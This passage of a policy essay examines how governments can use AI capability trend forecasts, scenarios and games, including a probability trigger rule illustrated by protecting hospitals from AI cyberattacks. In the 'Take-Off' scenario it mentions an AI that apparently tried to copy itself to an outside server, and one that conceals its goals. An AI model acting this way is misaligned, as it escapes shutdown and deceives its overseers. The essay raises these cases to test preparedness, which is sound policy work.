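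In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI can do software and cybersecurity tasks that take an expert days. METR found models doing roughly that in November 2026, five months after the office published the scenarios. The AI in the scenarios may be more reliable than the 50% success rate METR used, but officials who use "Slow Burn" as their cautious case should know that it now requires little further progress.

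The AI Security Institute uses trend extrapolation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The new estimate looked solid because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend by a wide margin. Leaving out one model at a time can show that a trend doesn't depend on any one of them, but not that the next model will follow it.

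The institute also ran out of hard tasks. The longest task took an expert 12 hours, only six took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. To keep success rates low enough to measure, the institute limits how much text a model can process on each task, so its results understate what the models can do.

The institute gives no probability that AI will reach a particular level by a particular date. It describes its curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It also says it tracks progress to help governments prepare, and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. Preparing requires estimating where the curve will go, and if the institute doesn't provide a range, officials who know the data less well will have to estimate one themselves.

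The two British efforts would be more useful together. The Government Office for Science asks departments to work out what to measure to tell which future is coming. The institute, whose staff helped to write the scenarios, already measures some things that would suit this purpose. In December 2025, it estimated the gap between the best proprietary and downloadable models at four to eight months. If the gap shrank to two months, that would be a signpost for "Open Frontier", and forecasters could estimate the probability of that happening by a given date. Integrated Strategic Forecasting offers a full procedure for combining the methods in this way.

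### Duties to forecast in the EU and the United States

European rules come closest to making a decision depend on a forecast. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

For its most powerful models, a company that signs has to:

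- divide each major risk into tiers, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached;
- estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far;
- write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm, and use them in estimating the probability and severity of that harm;
- add a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model and for how accurate similar assessments have been.

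The company may give its date as a range or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. It can go on developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding. This procedure combines the two methods, using scenarios to describe the harm and trends to help date it.

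A company can easily satisfy the duty with a vague answer. If it expects to reach the next tier "between 2027 and 2035", it can hardly be wrong, and it may rate a risk as "moderate" without giving a number. It also has a reason to name a late date, since people may ask whether it is ready if it names an early one.

The code allows companies to use forecasts made jointly with their competitors, which would make it harder for any one company to slant its forecast. The EU's AI Office could also check the forecasts against what happens. If five companies each gave a 90% range for four risks, about 18 of the 20 ranges should eventually contain the true date. If only 12 did, the office would know to treat the next round of ranges as too narrow. The companies already have to send the office their full safety frameworks, so collecting the dates would take almost no extra work.

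A company's plans also depend on what its rivals do. Some safety frameworks let a company advance further if a competitor may already be deploying an unsafe system. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A forecast of only the company's own technical progress would not account for a rival's deployment.

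In the defence law for 2026, the US Congress ordered the Department of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must analyse how today's AI could develop into artificial general intelligence, assess what America's rivals are doing, and propose a policy for adopting and controlling such systems. Its report to Congress is due in early 2027. The law mentions forecasts of AI's development but doesn't require probabilities.

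### Matching the method to the decision

A minister needs a date for some decisions, a list of possible problems for others, and practice for the rest.

| Decision | Best method | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Where to set a threshold, and when to start preparing | Trend forecast with a range | The answer is a number, and past data bear on it |
| Which contingency plans and legal powers to have ready | Scenarios | Officials need to find gaps before they know which ones will matter |
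| Who does what in a crisis | Games | Confusion between people shows up only when they have to act together |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Keeping this threshold up to date requires a trend forecast, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Anson Ho estimates that this compute halves every eight months, with a 95% range of about five to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about a 23rd of the compute after three years, with a range from a sixth to less than a hundredth. The Commission can change the threshold, and even the slow end of this range is a good reason to review it every year.

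A government can't use a legal power that its parliament hasn't granted, and passing a law can take years. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. A scenario in which one model writes essays, gives medical advice and produces code would have been enough to reveal this gap, without a prediction of ChatGPT's release date. GPT-3 could already do all of these things crudely.

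In "Take-Off", a leaked memo suggests that an AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. A British official who reads this can ask whether any minister could order the company to switch the system off if it runs in an American data centre. A lawyer can answer that question in a few weeks, so it is worth answering even if the scenario's probability is 2% rather than 20%.

Games find gaps of another sort, such as the missing threshold that left European officials arguing over whether they faced a national crisis.

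### A rule for when to act

A government can put a trend and a scenario together in a single rule. It should begin preparing when

probability > cost ÷ avoidable loss

The probability is the chance that AI crosses a dangerous threshold within the lead time, the time needed to prepare. The avoidable loss is the damage that preparation would prevent. The cost of preparing is the same either way, but it prevents that loss only if the danger arrives. If the cost is 1 and the avoidable loss is 20, preparing is worthwhile on average when the probability is above 1/20, or 5%.

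Suppose the government is considering spending £1 billion to protect hospitals from cyberattacks run by AI. (All the figures here are invented except the two doubling times.) To estimate the loss, officials work through an attack in a scenario like "Open Frontier", asking which systems would fail, for how long, and what doctors could do without them. They conclude that the attack would cost £30 billion if hospitals were unprepared and £10 billion if they were prepared. The avoidable loss is £20 billion, so the trigger is £1 billion divided by £20 billion, or 5%. Using the full £30 billion would set the trigger too low, because the programme can't prevent all the damage.

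The trend then gives the probability that such an attack becomes possible. Suppose this happens when AI can complete hacking tasks eight times as long as it can now, which takes three doublings of task length. Progress over a year typically differs from the trend by 0.8 of a doubling, and this difference grows with the square root of time. The table gives the chance of at least three doublings under each of the two rates that the AI Security Institute estimated three months apart.

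| Lead time | Doubling every 8 months (November 2025) | Doubling every 4.7 months (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | less than 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 3% | 29% |
| 18 months | 22% | 80% |

If protecting the hospitals takes a year, the government would have waited in November and started in February. In this case, uncertainty about which rate is right is a reason to start rather than wait. If the government gives each rate a 50% chance, the probability of crossing the threshold within the year is 16%, more than three times the trigger.

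The lead time matters as much as the trend. If the government could do the work in six months, it could safely wait under either rate. It may therefore be worth paying early for the slow parts, such as surveying hospital computers and negotiating contracts. These steps have much lower triggers. If spending £20 million on them made the difference between protecting the hospitals in time and being too late, the trigger would be 0.1%.

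### Where the rule breaks down

A model can cross a threshold on a test without causing harm, so anyone who treats the two as equivalent will act too often. If there is only a one in four chance that someone carries out a major attack soon after it becomes possible, the 29% falls to about 7%, which is still just above the trigger.

The rule also compares preparing now with never preparing, but a government can usually decide again in three months. If a programme takes a year, starting it today rather than in three months mostly adds protection in months 12 to 15. If the danger in those three months is small and waiting would bring much better data, officials may be right to wait even when the probability is above the trigger.

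The loss also depends on the scenario. In "Slow Burn", cyber defences generally keep up with attackers, so the programme might save only £2 billion and the trigger would be 50%. In "Take-Off", it might save £200 billion, for a trigger of 0.5%. The probability of crossing the threshold differs between the scenarios too. A government that won't assign probabilities to the scenarios therefore has no single trigger. It doesn't need one if the same decision is best in every scenario, but otherwise it has to weigh the scenarios somehow.

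The rule stops being useful when the loss is enormous. If a precaution costs £1 billion and the disaster would cost a million times that, the government should act when the probability exceeds one in a million. But officials can't use a trend line to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten million. If they treat human extinction as an infinite loss, every precaution passes the test, including precautions that contradict one another, such as slowing AI down to make it safer and speeding it up to stay ahead of a reckless rival. Robust decision making is better suited to such cases because it doesn't need agreed probabilities.

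Even when the rule works, it exposes the people who follow it to criticism. A minister who acts whenever the probability is just over 5% will spend money on about 19 false alarms for every real disaster. Acting before the real one saves enough to cover the cost of the others, but the press can criticise each false alarm as waste. Publishing the trigger in advance would help, because the minister could then point to a rule rather than defend each false alarm separately.

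### Warnings that changed little and stories that travelled far

Governments can fail to act on their own foresight exercises. In 2016, British officials simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which led to 22 recommendations. By June 2020, when Covid-19 was already in the country, the government had completed eight of them. Ministers may have had good reasons to delay some of the others, but a trigger rule would have required someone to state those reasons, either that a pandemic was too unlikely or that the work would save too little.

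*AI 2027*, by contrast, had no official status, but Vice President JD Vance read it within weeks of its publication. He discussed it in May 2025 with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

That exchange shows that the scenario reached someone powerful, but not that it changed any policy. Two months later the administration published an AI plan that prioritized speed and deregulation. In his answer, Vance reasons like the characters who choose to keep racing in one of the scenario's two endings. A vivid story can make leaders take a danger seriously without persuading them to respond as its authors would prefer.

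British officials may also have read *AI 2027*. The Government Office for Science's "Take-Off" shares several elements with it, including automated AI research, a race between the United States and China, an AI that conceals its goals, and a leaked memo. But these ideas were common in discussions of AI risk by 2026, so the office may have got them elsewhere.

Whether *AI 2027* was too persuasive depends partly on when one asks. Seven months after Vance's interview, its authors corrected their forecasting model, which pushed one of their main dates back by more than two years. Readers who never heard about the correction had more confidence in the early date than the evidence then justified. By November 2026 the authors once again expected a major milestone in 2027. Defenders can fairly say that anyone the scenario alarmed in 2025 gained time to prepare. But that benefit was luck to the extent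 that the original model was wrong, and an equally vivid but less lucky story would have used up officials' patience.

Researchers could measure how much a scenario persuades people. They could have one group of officials read the scenario and another read only the forecasts behind it, and ask both groups for probability estimates before and after reading. If the first group's estimates moved much further, the extra movement would have come from the storytelling.

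Investors may react to scenarios too. In February 2026, a scenario from Citrini Research, which writes for investors, reportedly moved share prices. A fall after publication is weak evidence that the scenario caused it, because prices also respond to other news on the same day. A better test would be to compare, hour by hour, the share prices of companies that the scenario described as victims with those of similar companies that it left out. If the named companies fell further and then recovered within weeks, investors had probably overreacted to the scenario. If the losses lasted, the scenario might have drawn attention to a risk that investors had overlooked, although later news could also explain the losses.

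### Is resilience enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think policy should rely much less on forecasts. They see AI as a "normal technology" that, like electricity, will take decades to spread through the economy. They also argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe amount to intuition and are too unreliable to guide policy. They would rather have governments build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as stronger cyber defences and better incident reporting.

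The record partly supports them. All four of the OECD's curves missed the actual pace of progress on software within 15 months, and the AI Security Institute had to revise its doubling-time estimate in half the time most governments take to pass a budget. Resilience also has an advantage under the trigger rule, because one measure can protect against several dangers. The £1 billion hospital programme, for example, would justify its cost without relying on any forecast about AI if it had a 25% chance of preventing £4 billion of damage by ordinary criminals.

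But a government can't build every kind of resilience at once, and each kind takes time. Officials who decide not to spend the £1 billion on hospitals are acting as though the chance of a disaster is below 5%, whether or not they have written down an estimate.

Short lead times make it harder for governments to avoid relying on forecasts. If downloadable models are still no more than eight months behind the best proprietary ones, then eight months after a company first shows that its AI can attack hospitals, anyone may be able to download a model that does the same, without the company's safeguards. A government that needs a year to protect its hospitals has to start at least four months before that first demonstration, when it has only a forecast to go on.

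Under the EU's code, companies have to consider the expected abilities of their models, as well as the current ones, when deciding how well to protect them from theft. A company that waits until a model is dangerous before securing its data centre may have the model stolen before the work is finished.

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest reply is that new technology spreads slowly, which gives society time to adapt. This helps more with job losses than with cyberattacks. AI can't put millions of people out of work until thousands of employers have reorganised around it, and officials can follow that change in employment statistics and adjust taxes or training in response. But a cyberattack needs only one capable group with one capable model. Governments can therefore rely mostly on resilience and good statistics to handle the effects of AI on jobs, but for cyberattacks and stolen models they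 need forecasts of what AI will be able to do before their defences are ready.
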